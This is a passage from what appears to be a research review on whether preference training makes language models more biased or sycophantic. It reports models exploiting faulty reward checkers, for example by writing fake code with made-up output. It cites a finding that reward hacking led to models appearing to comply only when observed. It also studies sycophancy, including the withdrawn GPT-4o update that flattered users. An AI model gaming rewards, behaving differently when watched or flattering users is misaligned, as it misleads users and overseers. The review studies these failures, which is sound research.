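The test was also severe because the simulated raters preferred the biased answer 75% of the time on all 29 biases. By comparison, 65% of Tversky and Kahneman's students preferred the argument from resemblance, and only one well-known fallacy was involved. Real preference data mixes such cases with many comparisons that involve no fallacy, and its answers are long enough for style to influence the rater's choice. The same bias would be much harder for a reward model to learn from such data than from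 hundreds of near-copies of a question.

The evidence of collapse comes from one model and one random seed. A second model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 45.8% to 60.0% normative answers when trained with the weighting, but Horter and colleagues compare it only with its untrained version. Seeds can matter a great deal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which five of ten training runs against the same judge collapsed. A fluke is unlikely here, though, because the collapse recurred in all the 3:1 runs with fixed or random weights.

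### Random errors do less damage

Most experiments with faulty labels introduce the errors at random. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps the chosen and rejected answers in up to 30% of pairs. Random errors at that rate still leave the better answer labeled as chosen in most pairs, so they should slow learning without reversing it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, a bias term and random noise. A model can keep raising its score by increasing the bias term, but it can't exploit the noise.

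Experiments with automatic checkers mostly show that models can still learn well when many rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all were correct. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model's peak score was 0.869 with a checker that wrongly rejected 30% of correct programs and accepted 30% of incorrect ones, compared with 0.892 when both rates were 5%. However, some models tolerate much less error. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed.

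Human errors are unlikely to be spread this evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, are wrong, and argues that disagreement is greater on complex or ambiguous prompts. If so, most labels on some prompts could be wrong.

Systematic errors can also do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a systematic shift in how raters used a graded scale barely affected reward models. Unlike a fallacy, such a shift presumably favours no particular kind of answer.

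In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random and systematic errors. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that they could corrupt. Random errors mostly just delayed learning. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

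The models had learned more than the rewarded word. In the "Certainly" runs, they put it before mostly sound reasoning. In the "python" runs, they wrote something that looked like Python code and made up its output. After testing many short phrases, Egashira and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends on how often a model already uses the rewarded phrase and whether answers that contain it tend to be right. Among phrases that went with wrong answers, common ones caused collapse and rare ones died out.

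The biased answers in the CogBias experiment were common before training and wrong by definition, so the collapse fits this pattern. A fallacy that the starting model almost never commits might fade even if the reward favoured it, as long as normative answers also earned a reward.

The direction of the errors also mattered. When the checker accepted any answer close to the correct one, learning stalled. When it accepted only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low, the results were worse, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers. Anchoring also pulls estimates in one direction, so a low overall error rate in the labels would be only weak evidence that anchoring was harmless.

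Egashira and colleagues rescued most of the stalled runs by using an accurate checker on every tenth training step, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse. If preference training behaves similarly, adding a small share of verified labels may not offset a strong bias in the rest.

Models don't learn to exploit every bias in a reward, though. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models learned to exploit six, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two.

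### Would the damage spread to other questions?

Horter and colleagues checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The model trained with weights scored 0.5 points lower than the untrained model, an insignificant difference. This is reassuring about the remedy, but they report no TruthfulQA score for the model that collapsed to 1.8%, so its performance on unrelated questions is unknown.

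They also tested transfer only with a corrected model. After weighted training on the BRU dataset, the model gave the normative answer to 44.3% of a sample of CogBias anchoring questions, up from 37.7% before that training. They interpret this as evidence of transferable knowledge of anchoring. But both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model may have only become more reliable at picking a letter.

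Evidence from training with automatic checkers is mixed. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, uncorrected reward errors reduced Llama-3.2-3B's score from 73.9 to 43.9 on science questions outside the training task. In another, incomplete tests for Python programs inflated the reward during training without changing accuracy on new problems.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models that had learned to exploit a faulty reward in one domain later misbehaved strategically, for instance by appearing to comply only when observed. It isn't clear that this applies to raters' judgment errors, because a model that gives the answer most raters prefer is behaving as its training was meant to make it behave.

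How far the damage spreads probably depends on whether the wrong labels have something in common. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), some or all of the mathematics training problems had wrong answer keys, taken from a model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The loss is small compared with the collapse on CogBias, perhaps because wrong answers to different mathematics problems have little in common that a model could apply to a new problem.

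The conjunction fallacy, by contrast, is the same mistake every time, so a model that had learned the fallacy itself could repeat it on new questions, while a model that had only learned which option to pick in each of 29 templates could not. Testing the collapsed model on biases absent from its training would help show which of the two it had learned.

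## Are released models more biased after tuning than before?

Horter and colleagues trained on labels of which three-quarters were wrong. Outsiders don't know how often a commercial developer's raters reward a fallacy, but they can ask a released base model and its tuned version the same questions. If the tuned version gives more biased answers, claim 1 holds for that pair. Testing claim 2 also requires a checkpoint that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Comparing released models can't test claim 3, because that would require changing the labels.

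Researchers have made several comparisons of models before and after tuning, and the answer depends a good deal on which bias they tested and how they got the base model to respond.

### Three biases in early models

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak and colleagues tested older models, released by OpenAI, Google and Mistral between 2020 and 2023, on about 7,800 questions generated from templates. Control questions contained a plain choice or argument, and treatment questions added the element that misleads people.

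In the test for the decoy effect, a control question might offer one phone at $130 with a quality rating of 40 and another at $350 with a rating of 60. The treatment version added a third phone, the decoy, that was plainly worse than one of them but not the other. People tend to favour the phone that is plainly better than the decoy. Itzhak and colleagues calculated separate scores for decoys that favoured the more expensive product and decoys that favoured the cheaper one.

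For the certainty effect, the control question offered a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment question multiplied both chances by four, giving a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. A cautious person can reasonably take the certain $3,000, but under the standard theory of rational choice, that person should also prefer the 25% chance of $3,000, because dividing both chances by four does not change which option is better. The bias score is how much more often a model picks the $3,000 option when it is certain than when it has a 25% chance.

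The table gives the scores for these two biases and for belief bias. A positive score means the model moved in the same direction as people do.

| Test | DaVinci (base) | DaVinci-002 | DaVinci-003 | T5 (base) | Flan-T5 | Mistral (base) | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy favours expensive product | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy favours cheaper product | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
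| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Most scores rise with tuning, and the certainty effect in OpenAI's models rises the most. DaVinci chose the $3,000 equally often in both versions of the question, while DaVinci-003 chose it 67 percentage points more often when the $3,000 was certain. Some of the other increases are less well supported; for example, the rise in the certainty effect from T5 to Flan-T5 was not statistically significant.

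Mistral-Instruct and Flan-T5 had only supervised fine-tuning, so only the comparison of DaVinci-002 with DaVinci-003 is evidence about preference training. Itzhak and colleagues treat DaVinci-002 as having had supervised fine-tuning and DaVinci-003 as having had RLHF as well. On that reading, preference training accounts for 0.43 of the 0.67 rise in the certainty effect. It accounts for much less of the rise in belief bias, because the score for invalid arguments rose from 0.04 to 0.55 before RLHF and to 0.65 after it.

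This is weak evidence for claim 2 in the case of the certainty effect, because OpenAI did not publish the details of how it trained either model, and the models may differ in more than RLHF. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether RLHF alone raised the scores.

When decoy scores are negative, a higher score means less bias. On decoys that favoured the expensive product, DaVinci scored −0.15 and DaVinci-003 scored −0.02, so the decoys affected the later model less.

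### Accuracy, belief bias and GPT-4

Accuracy on the logic problems rose along with belief bias across the three DaVinci models. This may be partly because of how Itzhak and colleagues define the belief-bias scores. They illustrate the bias with the misleading argument about diamonds and transparent gems, but their formal definition uses arguments on which belief and logic agree, which are valid arguments with believable conclusions and invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. A model's score is how much more often it judges these arguments correctly than it does neutral arguments of the same form.

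A model that guesses at everything therefore has a bias score of zero. If tuning teaches it to reject unbelievable conclusions but doesn't teach it any logic, it will get more of the invalid arguments right, and those same answers will raise its bias score. The model has become more biased in the sense that it now relies on what sounds true.

GPT-4 did not fit this pattern. It judged 84% of the arguments correctly, more than any of the DaVinci models, and its belief bias was somewhat lower than DaVinci-003's. The size of the difference is unclear because the paper reports two sets of figures for GPT-4. With one example in the prompt, its bias scores were 0.15 on valid arguments and 0.41 on invalid ones, compared with 0.20 and 0.47 for DaVinci-003. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.07 and 0.49 for GPT-4.

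GPT-4 did worse on decoys that favoured the expensive product, with a score of 0.38 against 0.00 for DaVinci-003 in the one-example test. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems in GPT-4's training data may have improved its logic, which would not have helped with choosing between phones. OpenAI never released GPT-4's base model, so nobody outside the company could check whether tuning had increased or reduced either bias.

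### Biases that a base model doesn't show

Because base models often respond to a question with more questions, Itzhak and colleagues tested the two kinds of model differently. They let the tuned models write an answer, but for the base models they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, with a correction for any answer that the model favoured regardless of the question. (In small-scale checks, applying the correction to the tuned models made little difference.)

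Alternatively, a base model might have a bias but not show it because it doesn't treat the prompt as a request to choose. Tuning would then reveal an existing bias.

Itzhak and colleagues tested this by putting a few worked examples before each question. The examples used arbitrary choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, to avoid hinting at an answer. With these examples in the prompt and no further training, the base Mistral model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct scored without them. For this bias and this model, the apparent effect of tuning could come entirely from learning the format.

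The objection applies only to Mistral, because the other base models' scores stayed low when they saw examples. It is incomplete even for Mistral, because Mistral-Instruct's certainty score also rose when the prompt contained examples. A gap between the two models may therefore remain when both see the same prompt.

Tuned models were sensitive to the format too. Adding a single arbitrary example to the prompt lowered DaVinci-003's certainty score from 0.67 to 0.43. That drop of 0.24 is as large as the rise from DaVinci to DaVinci-002, so a prompt change that should be irrelevant can change the score as much as a stage of training. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to hold the prompt fixed and should preferably be repeated with several prompts.

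A bias affects someone who asks the finished chatbot for advice in the same way whether tuning created it or only revealed it, but the remedy differs. If the base model already has the bias, cleaner preference labels alone may not remove it, because a developer would need labels that actively favour the normative answer.

### Moral advice from Llama 3.1

Cheung and colleagues, whose comparison of chatbots with the public came up earlier, also compared one model before and after tuning.

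In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) describes a study in which researchers first gave 285 Americans and four chatbots (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good. Dolan reports that the chatbots were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. In the conflicts between self-interest and the common good, the chatbots were also more altruistic than people.

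A model may answer "no" to "Should I act?" either because it prefers inaction or because it tends to say "no". A second experiment separated the two biases by asking questions in opposite forms. In 404 Media's example, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, and the question is either whether you leave the call to help or whether you stay on it. The experiment had 474 human participants according to Dolan, but 490 according to the abstract of an early preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. The chatbots again preferred inaction, and most of them also tended to say "no", though in the preprint GPT-4o did not. Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in a third experiment, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas.

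The before-and-after comparison used three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission bias and a strong tendency to say "no".

This supports claim 1 for two biases in one model. Centaur makes the result more informative, because it shows that tuning a Llama model doesn't inevitably produce these biases. Something in Meta's tuning for chat probably did. (Centaur is an imperfect control, since its training differed from Meta's in many ways besides its data.)

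Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour had induced the biases. The comparison can't establish that, because the chat version differs from the base model by all of Meta's tuning, and a company can teach caution through example answers as well as through raters' comparisons of answers. The researchers also didn't measure what raters preferred. Raters may have liked answers that advise against acting, or Meta may have trained the model to be careful and, as a side effect, made it more likely to say "no" in general.

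Maier's other argument, which doesn't depend on the Llama comparison, is that asking people to rate each response is not enough to detect such biases. As with the decoy effect, the individual labels are not wrong by themselves. One rater may reasonably approve of "no" to the question about leaving the call, and another may reasonably approve of "no" to the question about staying.

Results on moral dilemmas can also depend on how the question is presented. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up. Cheung and colleagues' result looks less vulnerable, because they varied the wording and, according to Dolan, saw the same patterns with different prompting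 methods. The greater worry is that the base model may have responded mainly to the layout of the question. It would then show no consistent preference for inaction and would look unbiased for the same reason that DaVinci looked immune to decoys.

### Survey questions: less bias after tuning

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, found a change in the opposite direction. They altered questions from the Pew Research Center's American opinion surveys in five ways known to shift people's answers. Three relied on people's tendency to agree when a question invites agreement, to respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow", and to favour options near the top of the list in written surveys. The other two added a "don't know" option or removed the middle of a scale.

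The study compared Llama 2 base models of three sizes with the corresponding chat models, which had undergone both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question instead of taking only the most likely one.

The alterations generally changed the chat models' answers less than the base models', especially when only the wording changed, such as "forbid" for "not allow". The exception was removing the middle option from a scale, which affected the chat models more. Most of these tests are therefore evidence against claim 1.

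Tjuatja and colleagues also introduced changes that people ignore, such as typing errors and scrambled letters inside words, and the chat models were *more* sensitive to those than the base models. Both the base and the chat model shifted significantly in 29 combinations of model size, question type and error. The chat model shifted more in 23 of them, and its shift was 81% larger on average. This is evidence against the chat models just being more rigid, because a model that gives the same answer 99% of the time would shift little in response to any change, including typing errors.

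The study comes a little closer than the others to separating the stages of tuning, because it included Solar, a version of the largest Llama 2 model with supervised fine-tuning only. Tjuatja and colleagues saw no clear effect from supervised fine-tuning, so they concentrated on RLHF. However, Meta did not make its chat model from Solar. A different company tuned Solar on different data, which might hide an effect that the two share.

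A chat model whose answers shift less is more consistent but not more accurate, because these opinion questions have no correct answers. The tests of the decoy and certainty effects also measure consistency. The disagreement with *Instructed to Bias* may come partly from how the researchers obtained answers. Tjuatja and colleagues repeated each question until the model chose one of the options, and with this method the Llama 2 base models showed human-like shifts. Itzhak and colleagues' base models mostly showed none, so tuning had little to reduce.

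### Tuned models predict people less well

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison to measure how closely models resemble people. They assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 208,000 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They then gave each model a transcript and recorded the probability it assigned to what the participant did next. A higher probability meant a better score.

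Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their tuned versions did in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models tuned to reason step by step. These gaps are small, since statisticians usually call even a difference of 0.2 small. They have grown over time, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

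The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. Binz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that base models pick up human heuristics and biases from text and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them.

Their measure can't directly test whether tuning makes models more biased, because a model becomes less human-like whether it corrects a human bias or exaggerates it. The measure is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to each human response, so lower is better. Suppose people give the biased answer 60% of the time. A model that expects this rate scores 0.67, the best possible. A more rational model that expects the biased answer 20% of the time scores 1.05, almost the same as the 1.06 for a more biased model that expects it 92% of the time.

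Another of their results helps to tell these apart. In the same example, the model at 92% still favours the biased answer, so its best guess matches the person 60% of the time, as before. The model at 20% favours the normative answer, so its best guess matches only 40% of the time. Binz and colleagues looked at such matches to test whether tuned models were simply more certain of the same answers. If that were the only change, the tuned models would have matched people at least as often as the base models, but they matched less often. Exaggerating what most people do therefore can't fully explain the gap, and the tuned models must sometimes favour a different answer from the one people usually give.

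That different answer isn't necessarily the rational one. A chatbot that says "no" to both versions of a moral dilemma contradicts itself, which is also unlike people, who mostly avoid doing so. Cheung and colleagues' results show a bias getting worse, but they are still consistent with a general loss of human-likeness. The average over hundreds of experiments could include many biases that shrank and some that grew.

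Binz and colleagues group the tuned models by purpose (following instructions, reasoning or handling images), so their main results don't separate supervised fine-tuning from preference training. They do show that the effect of tuning depends on the training data. Centaur, which was trained on a subset of the same experiments, predicted people's behavior 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model on tasks outside its training data.

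### Swapping the tuning data between two models

A finished model's biases could come from its base model or its tuning data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the two by swapping tuning datasets between models, a method they call cross-tuning. They used two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had tuned OLMo on a set of conversations called Tulu-2, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each base model on each dataset separately, with three random seeds per combination, which gave 12 models. They measured 32 biases in each, most of them with the CogBias questions about managers' decisions.

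They chose this pair because tuning had affected the two models differently. T5's scores had risen for the certainty effect and for belief bias on both valid and invalid arguments. In OLMo, belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53, but the certainty effect went from 0.00 to −0.13 and belief bias on valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32. On these last two tests, OLMo went from almost no bias to a bias opposite to people's, though the paper describes the changes as decreases. Tuning made OLMo more sensitive to irrelevant content in all three cases.

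The next table shows six of the 32 biases, each averaged over three seeds. These six illustrate the range of results rather than a typical result.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
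| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Information bias (seeking information that can't affect the decision) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The first four biases clearly depend on the base model. OLMo has a strong framing effect whichever dataset it is tuned on, and T5 has a weak one. Belief bias on valid arguments is negative in all six OLMo runs and positive in all six T5 runs. The halo effect and information bias don't depend on the base model in the same way. For example, information bias is high only when T5 is tuned on Flan.

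To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. Models with different base models were on average 12% further apart than models with the same one. The difference was 4% when models were grouped by tuning data and 1% when they were grouped at random. So the base model mattered more than the tuning data, but even two models with the same base model were far from alike. These results support the paper's conclusion that pretraining is the main source of biases, but only as a ranking of these two influences. They don't show that pretraining determines how biased a finished model will be.

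Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same ranking. This is useful support because those developers trained all the models' weights. To save money in the OLMo and T5 experiment, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a comparatively small set of added weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

Those shortcuts seem to have made a difference. The original Flan-T5 had a belief-bias score of 0.50 on valid arguments, while the three T5 models that the researchers tuned on Flan scored about 0.10. Across all the biases, scores for the original and retuned versions correlated at 0.59 for T5 and 0.49 for OLMo. The amount and method of tuning can evidently change the size of a bias severalfold, even when the base model and data source stay the same.

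Scores also varied by chance between training seeds. With OLMo and Tulu-2, the score for status quo bias (preferring things as they are) was −0.53 and −0.44 with two seeds and +0.27 with the third. A researcher who tuned only one model could have reported either a strong bias or its opposite. Part of this instability comes from the CogBias scoring, which divides the difference between two answers by the larger one. A model that allocates 90% of a budget with an anchor and 80% without scores 0.11, while one that allocates 10% with the anchor and nothing without scores 1, although both differences are 10 percentage points.

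"Pretraining" in this experiment also includes model size and architecture, which differ between OLMo and T5 along with the training text. Any of these could produce a lasting difference. The researchers also did not observe most of the biases in the base models, which scored close to zero on belief bias. They infer that the base models have a hidden tendency that tuning brings out. The Mistral result with the shirt examples makes such a tendency plausible, but it concerns one bias in one model.

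### What this means for preference training

The cross-tuning experiment varied only the supervised fine-tuning data. It had no raters, reward models or preference comparisons, so it can't show whether preference labels affect a model's biases more or less than its base model does.

The two-answer formula gives a reason to expect the starting model's biases to persist through preference training. If two starting models give the biased answer 10% and 40% of the time, and both are trained at an optimisation strength of 5 with raters who prefer that answer 60% of the time, the first model ends up giving it 46% of the time and the second 84%.

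The raters and the training were identical, but the second company's finished model is nearly twice as biased as the first's. Someone who saw only the finished models might conclude that the second company had hired worse raters.

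## What do agreement with users and overconfidence show?

Comparisons of released models do not show whether or how raters contributed to a change in bias. Researchers have studied sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, in human labels, reward models and trained models, so they can trace this error from one step to the next. The evidence on overconfidence has more gaps.

A researcher can measure sycophancy as a bias score by asking a model a question on its own, then asking it again with a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X is wrong. As in the Linda problem, we can't tell from the label why a rater preferred the wrong answer. The rater may share the user's false belief or be unable to tell that it is false, which are both errors of judgment. The rater may also know that the user is wrong but like the kinder answer.

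### Do raters prefer answers that agree?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature shifted the raters' choices when the other features were equal. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons it had not seen, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

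Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer was preferred, though not always the strongest. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. But a 56% preference for agreeing answers could matter if training is strong. By the two-answer formula, it would raise the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 45.5% at an optimisation strength of 5.

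That calculation assumes that the answers differ only in whether they agree with the user. When the user is wrong, they also differ in whether they are true, and the same regression showed that raters favor truthful answers. The label then depends on whether agreement or truth has the larger effect, and a regression on comparisons of all kinds can't determine that for false beliefs.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. They took comparisons from three datasets and had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user's claim, and whether the claim was valid. In the table, the margin is how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

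| Dataset | Who chose | Margin, all claims | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers being compared most often agreed with the user to the same degree. Where they differed, raters leaned towards the answer that agreed more, though partly because the user was right. The datasets conflict on invalid claims about morals and relationships, where agreement is a fault. Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured agreement with these claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it.

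A conjecture by Shapira and colleagues would explain this. They expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagined themselves as the user. The datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so this comparison is only weak evidence for the conjecture.

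Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that rewarding agreement can cause problems even when raters have good reasons for it. If users are right in most of the comparisons, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and also reward agreement with users who are wrong.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They paired an answer that corrected the user and explained why with one that agreed. To make the agreeing answer as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet.

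The crowdworkers tended to prefer answers that corrected the misconception, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. None of them had voiced the belief in the prompt, so they had less reason than a user would to defend it. Their mistakes therefore look more like failing to spot a falsehood than being swayed by flattery. The answers that agreed with the misconception were unusually persuasive, so these results may overstate how often raters make this mistake with ordinary answers.

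### Reward models favour the correction on most prompts

Sharma and colleagues gave the same misconceptions to the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained this reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and a language model's judgments of harmlessness. It scored the agreeing answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, but this may only show that it gives higher scores to answers with more content. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, though for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

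Shapira and colleagues, whose theorems link a reward gap to a change in the model's behaviour, measured that gap on factual questions. They added to each question either a hesitant wrong suggestion from the user or a second turn in which the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to endorse the user's mistake and 64 when instructed to correct it. Publicly available reward models scored all 128 answers.

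The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrective ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger for the challenge than for the suggestion, and it was similar across datasets and reward models. A developer who looked only at the average over all prompts could conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy, and miss the prompts on which it rewards it.

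The language model was instructed to write these answers. When it agrees with users without being told to, its answers might be more hedged and might score differently. The study also has no human labels for the same prompts, so it can't show whether the reward models reproduced their raters' preferences on that third of prompts or developed a preference that the raters never had.

### The same reward model can raise or lower sycophancy

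Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to an SFT model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The result is more informative because they had measured the gap on answers from a different model, and its sign still carried over.

Opposite changes on two groups of prompts can cancel out in the average. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time, and optimisation raises this rate to 50% on 35 out of 100 prompts and lowers it to 5% on the other 65. The overall rate is then 20.75%, so the average barely changes even though the model now agrees with the mistake much more often on about a third of the prompts.

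In the experiment, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than the SFT model. This supports claim 2 (the rise occurs in preference training) for one pair of models. The result is a little surprising because the gap favoured correction on most prompts. The gaps that favoured agreement may have been larger, or they may have occurred on questions where the SFT model's answers were less settled and so easier to change.

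Sharma and colleagues got mixed results from Claude 2's reward model, using three measures:

- **Feedback sycophancy:** praising a text more when the user says they like it.
- **Answer sycophancy:** changing an answer to fit the user's suggestion.
- **Mimicry sycophancy:** repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath.

When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model, mimicry sycophancy rose instead, as did feedback sycophancy. The two procedures started from different models and used different prompts, and Sharma and colleagues left the interaction for later work.

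They also had the reward model score each conversation with an extra exchange added at the start, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Selecting responses by these scores consistently produced less sycophancy than selecting by the original ones. The reward model evidently contained information about which answers were true that its original scores did not fully reflect.

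### How training can increase both truthfulness and sycophancy

In some of these results, optimising for human preferences clearly made a model more truthful. For example, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic about the 266 misconceptions, and found that using Claude 2's reward model to select its answers made them more truthful. A reward that favours the truth on most questions will usually have that effect.

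When the reward model chose the best of 4,096 answers on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%. The reward model favoured the agreeing answer on only 45% of these misconceptions, but the 75% is not overshoot, because the language model had been instructed to agree at the start and selection moved its answers towards the truth. Any test of claim 4 (that the model overshoots its raters) needs to account for the starting rate.

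Truthfulness and sycophancy can also increase together because tests measure them differently. A truthfulness test usually uses plain questions, while a sycophancy test measures how much the user's opinion changes the answer. If training improves a model's answers to plain questions more than its answers to questions with a wrong suggestion, both sets of answers become more accurate but the bias score still rises, as can happen with belief bias.

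### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI began to roll out on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, fresher data, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that, together, these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had earlier blamed too much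 focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

The mechanism resembles the one in the regression on HH-RLHF. A reward can favour both agreement and truth, and the balance between them determines which way the model moves. A developer can shift that balance without anyone's preferences changing, by giving more weight to labels from a source where agreement counts for more. Thumbs-up ratings also come from the person who holds the belief, the condition Shapira and colleagues expect to be worst.

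Users' approval was a poor guide to the quality of the update. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt "slightly off", but nobody specifically tested for sycophancy before release. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

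This supports claim 1 for two versions of one product, since the later version was noticeably more sycophantic. The company blames the reward signals, and if it is right, this is also evidence for claim 2. But its assessment was early, it published no measurements, and it changed several things at once. To support claim 3 (the direction of the labels causes the rise), the company would have had to train the same update without the thumbs data, or with a different signal in its place.

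### Sycophancy before preference training

If people's preferences created sycophancy, models never trained on preference labels should not show it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises early tests of this, which had conflicting results. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models, and found that instruction tuning increased it. That same year, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated part of Perez and colleagues' test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

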